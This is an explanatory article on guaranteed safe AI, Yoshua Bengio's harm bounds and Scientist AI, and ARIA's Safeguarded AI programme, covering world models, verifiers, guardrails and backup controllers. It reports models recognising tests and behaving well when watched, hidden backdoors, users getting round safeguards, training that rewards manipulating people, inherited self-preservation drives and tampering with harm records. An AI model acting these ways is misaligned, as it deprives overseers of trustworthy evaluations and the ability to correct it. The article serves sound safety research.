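# Yoshua Bengio, guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

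## What guaranteed safe AI proposes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee, either a proof that the system will stay within stated limits or a mathematically justified bound on the probability that it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues), a position paper that appeared in May 2024, named and defined the family. One of its seventeen authors was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a founder of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. In August 2024 Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that builds on the same idea.

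### Proof and testing

Guaranteed safe AI starts from formal verification. This means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only some of those cases.

A small program shows the difference. Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, take a loop in the Java language that walks through a list of whole numbers and adds up those below 100. A language model rewrites it as a single expression for Spark, a system for processing large datasets: replace every number of 100 or more with zero, then sum the list. A tester would feed both versions some lists and compare the totals, but agreement on a thousand lists leaves the next one open. Bhatia and colleagues instead require that

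∀σ. S(σ) = T(σ),

which means that the source program S and the target program T return the same result for every input σ. There are infinitely many lists, so nobody can establish this by running the programs. The language model therefore also proposes a loop invariant, a statement that stays true before and after each pass of the loop. Here it states that after *i* numbers the running total equals the new expression applied to the first *i* numbers. An automated theorem prover confirms that the statement is true at the start, when both totals are zero, and that one more pass cannot make it false. It must then be true at the end of a list of any length.

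Nobody has to trust the language model that suggested the invariant. The same goes for longer proofs if the AI supplies a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that hallucinated nonsense does no damage here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Dalrymple and colleagues note that humans can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

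### Why tests fall short

AI companies mostly judge their models by testing them before release and by red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke failures. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that both methods find real faults, which developers can fix, but argue that finding no more faults doesn't show a model is safe. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

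A test record without failures can still be used to estimate a failure rate. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have about a 37% chance of completing such a run without a failure. The estimate also holds only if road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and the old record would then be weak evidence about the new risk. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to make such shifts routine, because its use will itself create unprecedented situations.

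Unlike a car, a capable AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. This worry was largely theoretical in 2024, but evidence for it has grown since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all twelve models it examined could tell tests from real use well above chance, and that the newest model in each commercial family did best.

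A model's ability to recognise tests leaves evaluators with less evidence, although it does not show that the model exploits that ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. The Consensus also judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

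Better experiments can yield stronger bounds. If two detectors fail independently and each misses a hazard at most once in *n* times, both will miss it at most once in *n*² times. But independence is an assumption about the world, and every test relies on the further assumption that its inputs resemble those the system will receive later. Dalrymple and colleagues want such assumptions stated explicitly in a mathematical model from which the guarantee follows.

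### The three parts

On their definition, the guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It takes in a state of the world and an action, and it returns what might happen next. With S for the possible states, A for the actions and O for the observations, it is a function

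m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Here Δ(O × S) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and state, and P for sets of such distributions. The output is a set because modellers often face Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach probabilities, and so cannot justify a single distribution. A model for a self-driving car, for instance, can list every step a pedestrian might take instead of predicting one, and the guarantee then has to hold for each of them. The model must cover all future effects that bear on safety, and where it is imprecise it should err towards including too much. It can leave out the rest of the world.

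The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. "Never cause a collision", for example, is a rule about the positions of cars and people, which are defined mathematically only in the world model. The specification takes the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model as inputs, and assigns the pair a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of completing a journey without a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode how much risk a society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. They also exclude scores without an upper limit so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising.

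The specification defines a value, and the verifier has to establish it. The verifier takes in the policy, the world model and the specification. It returns a proof certificate, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that grows more accurate with more computation. If the result falls within a permitted range, the system qualifies. How developers built the AI does not matter, nor whether anyone understands its inner workings, because its outputs take effect only after verification. (ARIA's name for a workflow of this kind is a gatekeeper.)

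For each part, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if implemented successfully. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Part | Low | Higher | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
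| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in plain language, which a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated red-teaming that adapts to the system's responses | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring to zero |

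Levels 0 and 5 of the world-model scale both have no world model. At level 0, the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data, while level 5 needs no assumptions because the safety rule holds in every possible world. A single system can also mix levels. For example, engineers might model a sensor with full rigour and social behaviour with much less.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At levels 6 and 7, the search for failures would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but this tells an operator little about what it has covered after a finite time. Level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered. Level 10 requires a proof concise enough for humans to read and check. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system could meet the definition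 without having what the paper regards as a strong guarantee.

### From C to Rust

One of the paper's examples is translating old software. Much of it is written in C, which does little to stop a program from corrupting its own memory. Rust, a newer language, blocks such errors before the program runs. The AI system is a language model that writes the Rust version. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in the relevant respects and free of specified classes of security flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues name no verifier for this example, and in 2024 they could cite only simple cases that had been solved, such as that of Bhatia and colleagues.

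Two and a half years later, Kim, Ryu and Hong carried out much of the example in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026), though they do not present their work as guaranteed safe AI. A language model translated 519 C programs into Rust, most of them short (13 lines on average). An AI agent then wrote mathematical proofs, which the program Rocq checked.

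A mathematical description of the intermediate language into which both C and Rust compile serves as the world model, together with models of the library functions and limits on the inputs that the researchers set by hand. The specification is refinement, which requires that the C program could also have done whatever the Rust program can do. This is slightly weaker than equivalence. The verifier, Rocq, confirmed that 486 translations were correct for every permitted input and for runs of any length. A translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The proofs cover only the first half of the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. For security, the translations rely on Rust's protection against memory errors, which removes one class of flaw.

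Seven of the other translations used features that the tool does not support, and 26 produced counterexamples. Three of those were real errors. In one, the C program stores the length of a piece of text in a 32-bit number, so it treats a text of 2³² + 3 characters as having length 3 and copies three characters. The Rust version works through the entire text and crashes. Two existing tools, which cover only part of the possible inputs, failed to produce a valid example of this fault, which is unsurprising because the text takes up more than four gigabytes. The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms. The proofs were sound, but they were about a model in an intermediate language that does not preserve everything about the original C.

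### The medical agent

Because people designed C and Rust, they could write down how programs in those languages behave. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a medical diagnosis agent that reads clinical notes and scans and proposes treatment. Its specification calls for precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and its world model has to describe human physiology, pathology and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Neither has a complete formal version. Better physics would not be enough to produce one, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer from data.

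A safety rule for such an agent would presumably also forbid it to harm patients, which requires a definition of harm. The paper's appendix offers one based on causal models, which describe how a change in one variable would alter the others. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose that outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.8. If the agent's advice leaves a patient at 0.6 and another drug would have brought 0.9, the agent has caused harm. If the default is instead 0.5, because patients this ill usually fare badly, the same advice causes no harm. The result therefore depends on the choice of default, which no proof can supply. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as a starting point and concede that implementing it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

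### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee always depends on assumptions. The earlier edition of the Singapore agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The C-to-Rust work shows how much can depend on those assumptions. Two of the three real errors appear only when the computer cannot provide the memory that a program requests. The C program then receives a null pointer and continues, while the Rust program crashes. Kim and colleagues note that they could change their model so that memory requests never fail. The two translations would then count as correct, without any change to the code.

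A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which a policy provably meets its specification over *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that comes to about 90% over a thousand steps and about 61% over five thousand. Because the assurance weakens the longer the system runs, one remedy they suggest is to deploy it for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. They also want monitors to detect signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over, because shutting a system down can itself be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car.

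Dalrymple and colleagues recommend keeping testing as part of a portfolio of methods, from quick evaluations to full verification, because nobody knows when AI systems will reach dangerous levels of capability and developers will need the best protection available at that moment. They argue that the more demanding methods have benefits of their own. Outsiders can read and dispute a written specification. Rival states could check a proof certificate without trusting each other, much as the parties to nuclear treaties verify one another's activities. Once good specifications and verification methods exist, applying them to the next system should take far less work.

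The authors also expect useful results even if the most ambitious versions fail. Possible applications include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that work only in a permitted location or for a limited time, and computer security. Others take a similar view of computer security. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal verification can remove entire classes of vulnerability from the infrastructure around AI systems, though it cannot eliminate all risks, and AI coding agents could make it practical for components that were previously too laborious to verify.

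## What drew Bengio to guarantees, and his own version of them

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio writes that he long minimised colleagues' warnings about AI safety and fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find a fix in time. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he could no longer believe this. In 2023 he told the BBC that AI's potential for misuse had left him feeling "lost" and questioning the value of his life's work, according to *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*.

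By the end of that year he was working on a technical remedy. In a December talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), he asked how researchers could get quantitative guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. (A posterior is the probability given to each candidate theory after taking the data into account.) At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple of ARIA had found that their research agendas were very similar. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in the position paper that the four later wrote with others.

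Bengio set out his reasons in a blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). He argues that nobody knows how to control an AI more capable than people, and that commercial and military competition will probably keep driving capabilities forward even if governments regulate. Because human survival is at stake, he wants the strongest guarantees available. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him, because he wants his children to have a future.

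When Bengio joined Safeguarded AI in August 2024, he told MIT Technology Review that AI would have to check AI, because the systems are becoming too complicated for people to check. His method relies on a neural network that learns the theories and also searches them for danger. In *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), ARIA described his agenda as closely aligned with its plan for a gatekeeper.

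### Many theories instead of one

Most training methods settle on a single explanation of the data. Bengio objects that many explanations may fit equally well, and that even unlimited observations may not show which variables cause which. A network that has settled on the wrong explanation can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, such as whether an action will kill people.

He proposes that the AI keep every theory the data do not rule out. Each theory is something like a computer program, and before seeing any data the AI gives a program of length L a probability proportional to 2^(−L). If L is measured in bits, a program ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. The data then change the weights by Bayes' rule:

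P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

When someone proposes an action, the AI searches for a theory that is plausible given the data and predicts serious harm. If it finds one, it rejects the action. Bengio reasons that the correct theory must be among the plausible ones, so if none of those predicts serious harm, the correct theory doesn't either.

Bengio's approach also requires specifying what counts as harm. He would describe the relevant harms in ordinary language, perhaps drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and have the AI keep all the plausible interpretations. He would not ask people to label examples, because a network could fit the labels without learning the concept of harm.

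### The harm bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though which one is unknown. Following the majority fails if the correct theory is in the minority. The most pessimistic theory's estimate of harm is always a safe upper limit, but a large set will probably include a theory that predicts disaster whatever the proposal. They therefore count a pessimistic theory only if the data leave it plausible enough.

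Their first bound assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and that the true theory is one of a countable list of distinct theories and starts with a probability above zero. They multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and select the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm that this theory predicts is at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

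An agent's own actions change what it observes next, so independence is unrealistic. The second bound drops it. Choose a cut-off α between 0 and 1, and rank the theories by posterior. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) on the list.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action.

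The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. They compare this inverse to a share price: if the price were too likely to multiply by 1/δ, a buyer could expect a profit, which is impossible when the price does not rise on average. So the chance that the true theory's posterior *ever* falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above the cut-off, and the theory remains on the list.

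### An invented example

Suppose an AI has three theories about a proposed action. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.009, or about 0.012. If α is 0.05, theory C drops off the list and the worst remaining estimate is 0.02. If α is 0.005, C stays and the worst estimate is 0.9. A plain cut-off on the posterior would give the same results here. An operator who refuses any action with an estimated probability of harm above 5% would allow this one when using the average or an α of 0.05, but refuse it when using an α of 0.005.

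If C is true, the higher cut-off lets through an action that does harm nine times out of ten, but if A is true, the lower one blocks an action that is safe 999 times in 1,000. An AI with millions of theories will nearly always have one under which a given action is disastrous, so a low enough cut-off would stop it from doing almost anything.

The theorem shows how the choice of α affects the probability that the guarantee holds. If the three theories began with equal probabilities of one third, an α of 0.05 requires δ to be above 0.15, so the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 85%. With α at 0.005, that probability rises to just under 98.5%. If the true theory had started at one in a million, a 99% guarantee would need α to be below one in a hundred million.

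### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list specifies which features are rewarded, and the agent learns about it from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. This is meant to mimic cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of explosion is above a set limit.

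Bengio describes the calculations in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as exact, since there are only 1,024 possible hidden lists. In 10,000 games per setting, the cautious guardrail rarely intervened when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, and the agent earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

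That is a modest result, because the game favoured the bound: the true theory was on the list and no neural network had to approximate anything. A 95% guarantee would still require α to be below about 0.00005, close to the end of the scale where the agent can do very little. With larger values of α, the inequality held more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous options. When the real chance of an explosion was one half, the estimates at these values were usually too low.

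### How this differs from a formal proof

The theorems are proved in the ordinary sense, but they differ from formal verification, in which a checker can confirm that a particular program meets a requirement within a stated model. Bengio's bound applies to a real system only if the true theory is among the candidates and the system calculates the posterior correctly. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic set of theories, so Bengio wants to train a neural network to approximate it. In 2024 he hoped that the estimate would converge to an exact upper bound on risk as computing power grew.

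A network can err by treating a false theory as plausible, which mostly makes it too cautious. Bengio worries far more that it will miss plausible theories. Sampling from the network will not reveal them, because it almost never produces theories to which it assigns a very low probability. He suggests searching beyond the theories that the network rates as likely, and making sure that the AI evaluates every theory in the scientific literature. It could then miss only theories that humans have missed too, but a new kind of AI may well create dangers that nobody has written about.

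Even a complete list does not settle what the AI means by harm. One theory may count the harm that occurs, and another the harm that somebody records. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, after which the data favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a low enough α, both theories will very probably still be on the list before the first tampering. If the guardrail counts tampering as harm, it could therefore block the first attempt.

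In the 2024 post, Bengio describes the stricter check that Dalrymple preferred, in which a neural network would construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory assigns too much probability to harm. Bengio thought a proof would be better still, but he was also willing to rely on a thorough search that finds no such theory. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows both.

### From guardrail to Scientist AI

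The 2024 theorems concern the decision to allow or refuse an action. They assume that the AI making the estimates reports them honestly. In 2025 Bengio turned to this assumption. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and keep increasing intelligence. Bengio thinks current training instead encourages the pursuit of goals. A language model first learns to imitate people, and may pick up their drive for self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which encourages it to influence them.

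Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the alternative. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year.

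### The 2026 safety case

LawZero published its formal argument in July 2026, in a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a network called the Predictor, which receives a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior.

Its training data separate what people have said from what is known. If somebody claims on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data record only that this person made the claim. The Predictor must then explain why the person made it, and one explanation it has to assess is that the Earth really is flat. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter as facts. An operator can later ask whether something is true, which takes a different form from asking what a person would say about it.

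The second requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It may learn to forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but developers may not select a version because they liked those effects. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that repeatedly moves one step left or right. Forecasting "right" makes a move to the right more likely, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number towards +5. Their symmetry condition rules this out, because any push to the right at one position requires an equal push to the left at the mirror position. The condition still allows the Predictor to steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this limit and that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

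The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If, for example, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the limit would be 100%, which rules nothing out.

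The inequality follows almost directly from how C and R are defined, so the case for safety depends on both being small. The authors argue that they are, but do not prove it. They reason that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a random network would almost never give, and that C should be modest because training contains no signal that favours dangerous effects. The argument for C seems weaker to me, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and dangerous behaviour could come along with something that training does reward.

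 Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental links, and their theorem requires them to stay limited.

The 2026 theorem also differs from the 2024 bound because it limits harm as estimated under the posterior, rather than harm under the true theory. It therefore doesn't cover dangers that the data do not reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system, and agents built on top of the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that excluding these agents leaves much to governance, because people can easily turn a predictor into an agent by adding software around it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was extending the mathematics to agents by training the agent and its guardrail together.

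In the same interview he distanced himself from the field's more formal approaches. A complete proof of safety needs a formula for harm, which he considers "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. The Predictor instead works with descriptions in ordinary language, and should become less certain when a description has several plausible meanings. He promises a vanishingly small probability of failure, not zero. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

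In another 2026 interview Bengio said that mathematical results could now give guarantees about the good behaviour of AI, and that two years earlier he would have called this impossible. But in 2024 he was already asking whether enough computing power could help to design "a provably safe AGI", and he described a promising path towards one and published the harm bounds. His account to 80,000 Hours was more accurate. He said that about eight months of mathematical work had turned intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions. The 2024 theorems took the posterior as given, while the new theorem in 2026 was about the network that training produces.

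No system yet meets those conditions. Bengio and colleagues specify what software must achieve to sort claims from facts, but do not provide a finished algorithm. When Wiblin suggested training a rough first version within months or a year, Bengio replied that this was the plan, and that the mathematics would probably not apply to that version. In November 2026 Be Giant still described the system as one that researchers were building.

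## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: the design and what became of it

Safeguarded AI started from a more formal version of the idea than Bengio now pursues. In the original design, an AI system could operate only after a small program had accepted a mathematical proof that the system met its safety specification. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out this plan in a thesis titled *Safeguarded AI*. The programme aimed to demonstrate the design in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials, and to outperform existing operations there.

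### The gatekeeper workflow

The workflow begins with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Engineers make several copies of it and train each for a different job.

Suppose the goal is an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Some copies help write the world model. One extracts equations from scientific papers, another works from measurements, and a third questions grid engineers. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and turns their decisions into a safety specification. The copies only propose changes, and people review every change before it takes effect.

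Another copy becomes the system that will run the grid. It learns by trial and error in simulation, and the training also favours networks that are easy to verify. If the verifier finds conditions in which the network breaks the specification, engineers can add those conditions to the training data.

A separate copy then searches for a proof that

∀C ∈ I, P(the system behaves unsafely in C) ≤ p.

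Here I is the set of all plausible starting conditions, and C is one of them, such as a cold evening with two power stations out of service. The limit p applies to each condition separately, so good performance on ordinary days cannot make up for a dangerous cold evening. A small, formally verified checker examines the proof certificate. If the checker accepts the proof, the system goes into service. Otherwise, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again.

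Dalrymple wanted to limit the AI copies that write the world model and specification to roughly human-level capability, but the grid controller and the proof-searching AI could be far more capable than people. The difference makes sense because people have to understand and audit a world model, whereas a program checks the proof.

### One chance in 10,000

The thesis gives an example of a specification for an AI controller. In slightly simplified notation, it is

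P(∃v : Harmed(v, AI acts) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing)) < 10⁻⁴.

In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To test this, the world model runs twice with the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events. The AI acts in the first run and does nothing in the second. The formula counts a pair of runs if at least one person *v* comes to harm in the first but not in the second.

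If a storm cuts off a patient's ventilator in both runs, the case does not count against the AI. It does count if the AI disconnects the patient's street, which would otherwise have kept its power, to protect the rest of the grid. It counts even if the decision saves a thousand other people. The formula also treats harm to one person and harm to a thousand as the same event.

This rule does not state a time period, which matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year. It also does not settle what "nothing" means. If nobody balances the grid in the second run, most people lose power anyway, and the AI will hardly ever count as the cause of harm. Comparing the AI with the grid's present operators would be a much stricter test. Dalrymple offered the formula only to illustrate what the programme's specification language should be able to express.

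### The backup controller

Checking every possible case in advance may take far too much computation, so the thesis allows the verifier to work while the system is running instead.

Before each action, the verifier must show that a backup controller would very likely still be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup controller takes over. The backup can still make the system safe because the verifier checked that recovery was possible before allowing the previous action. As with a loop invariant, each permitted action keeps recovery possible for the next step.

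A slow verifier therefore makes the system less useful, but not less safe. On a grid, for instance, the backup might cut off some customers that the main controller could have kept supplied. The argument still relies on the world model, so the design also includes monitors that compare incoming sensor data with what the model allows.

### The strands and the money

ARIA divided the work into three strands. Dalrymple meant each to answer a particular doubt.

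| Strand | Doubt | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Even with a specification, an AI trained to satisfy it provably would not be competitive. | A trained controller with a verified safety bound that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
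| Applications | Even if such an AI were competitive, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. | An organisation that keeps such a system in everyday use |

The tooling strand was to produce a common language for very different models, because hazards cross the boundaries between fields. A lockdown during an epidemic, for example, changes the demand for electricity. The strand would also supply the proof checker and a database that tracks every change to a model.

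ARIA set aside £18m of the £59m budget for a single machine-learning award to a non-profit organisation. Another £14.2m was for the tooling platform and its user interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The tooling would be public, but the machine-learning work would be done under strict security because Dalrymple expected its results to make AI accidents rarer but misuse easier.

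In a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple relaxed the success criterion for the machine-learning strand. The first version had required proven upper limits on risk. The revision also allowed estimates that become exact only with unlimited computation, provided the system actively searches for the worst case. This standard is level 7 on the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, just short of a strong guarantee. The change also allowed methods like Bengio's.

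ARIA appointed Bengio to give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, particularly on machine learning and applications, the two strands it later cut back.

### The hoped-for agreement

Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would also change international politics. If governments and companies were convinced that guarantees were achievable, they might agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees. Eventually these systems would help defend humanity against rogue AI, and it would then be safe to use superhuman AI more freely.

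In the thesis, Dalrymple models this as a game. An agreement is stable if no party can gain by leaving while the others stay, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. He says an agreement could work if the restrictions need to last less than 15 years and verified systems bring in more than 5% of the potential value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

The revised thesis puts current opinion at 30 years and 3%, where cooperation does not seem worthwhile. The hope was that a successful programme would shift opinion to 13 years and 6%. In this model, even success would have only narrowly met both thresholds, although Dalrymple expected the reality to be better, at 10 years and 20%.

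### What ARIA changed, and why

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. According to the programme's funding page, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals for the £18m award. ARIA cancelled the award late in 2025, shortly before the deadline.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. When the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

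The forecast has held up well for proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the cancelled strand also had to train controllers for physical systems and prove limits on the harm they could cause, and proofs about software libraries do not show that frontier models can do that.

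ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications strand. Nine teams were working in the first phase, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) lists the drug company AstraZeneca among the participants. ARIA let these projects run to their scheduled end, but did not invite proposals for the larger projects on physical systems planned for the second phase.

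ARIA gives its reason on the main *Safeguarded AI* page. The strand was meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, which ARIA concluded events had disproved. A safe channel offers little protection if an attacker can use another one, so ARIA decided to focus on protecting the likely targets of attacks.

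By May 2026 Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, became director. It is unclear whether Bengio is still scientific director. The new programme thesis does not mention him. ARIA's team list in November 2026 also omits him, but it omits Ammann too, so his absence from it is not good evidence that he has left.

### From verified AI to verified software

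In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in the thesis *Safeguarded AI*. The £18m from the machine-learning strand went to tooling. Ammann judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, though the thesis does not explain why, and turned instead to making society more resilient.

The new plan changes the role of AI as well as the list of applications. In 2024 the programme aimed to verify AI systems. Under the new plan, AI agents do much of the verifying, and the first targets are mostly software that people already depend on.

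Existing proof tools were designed for human users. Ammann wants a database that many AI agents can use at once, and that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. The database would also hold shortcuts for systems too complicated to analyse directly, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. One such shortcut is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number that falls as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. An AI can do the hard work of finding a shortcut and a trusted program can check it, as with proofs.

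Verified controllers for energy, transport and medical devices, with monitors and backup controllers, remain a later ambition. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will invite more applications in 2027, the year the programme is due to end.

For now, the applications strand concentrates on cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA argues that an attacker on a network can only send bits to a program. A specification can therefore, in principle, cover everything the program may do in response, which is much harder for a hospital or a power grid. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs come from attacks that do not involve phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers, so most of the cost would remain even if the verified software were perfect.

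The main obstacle has been labour. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has made this kind of work much faster. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny but only 27% of those in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI helped to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

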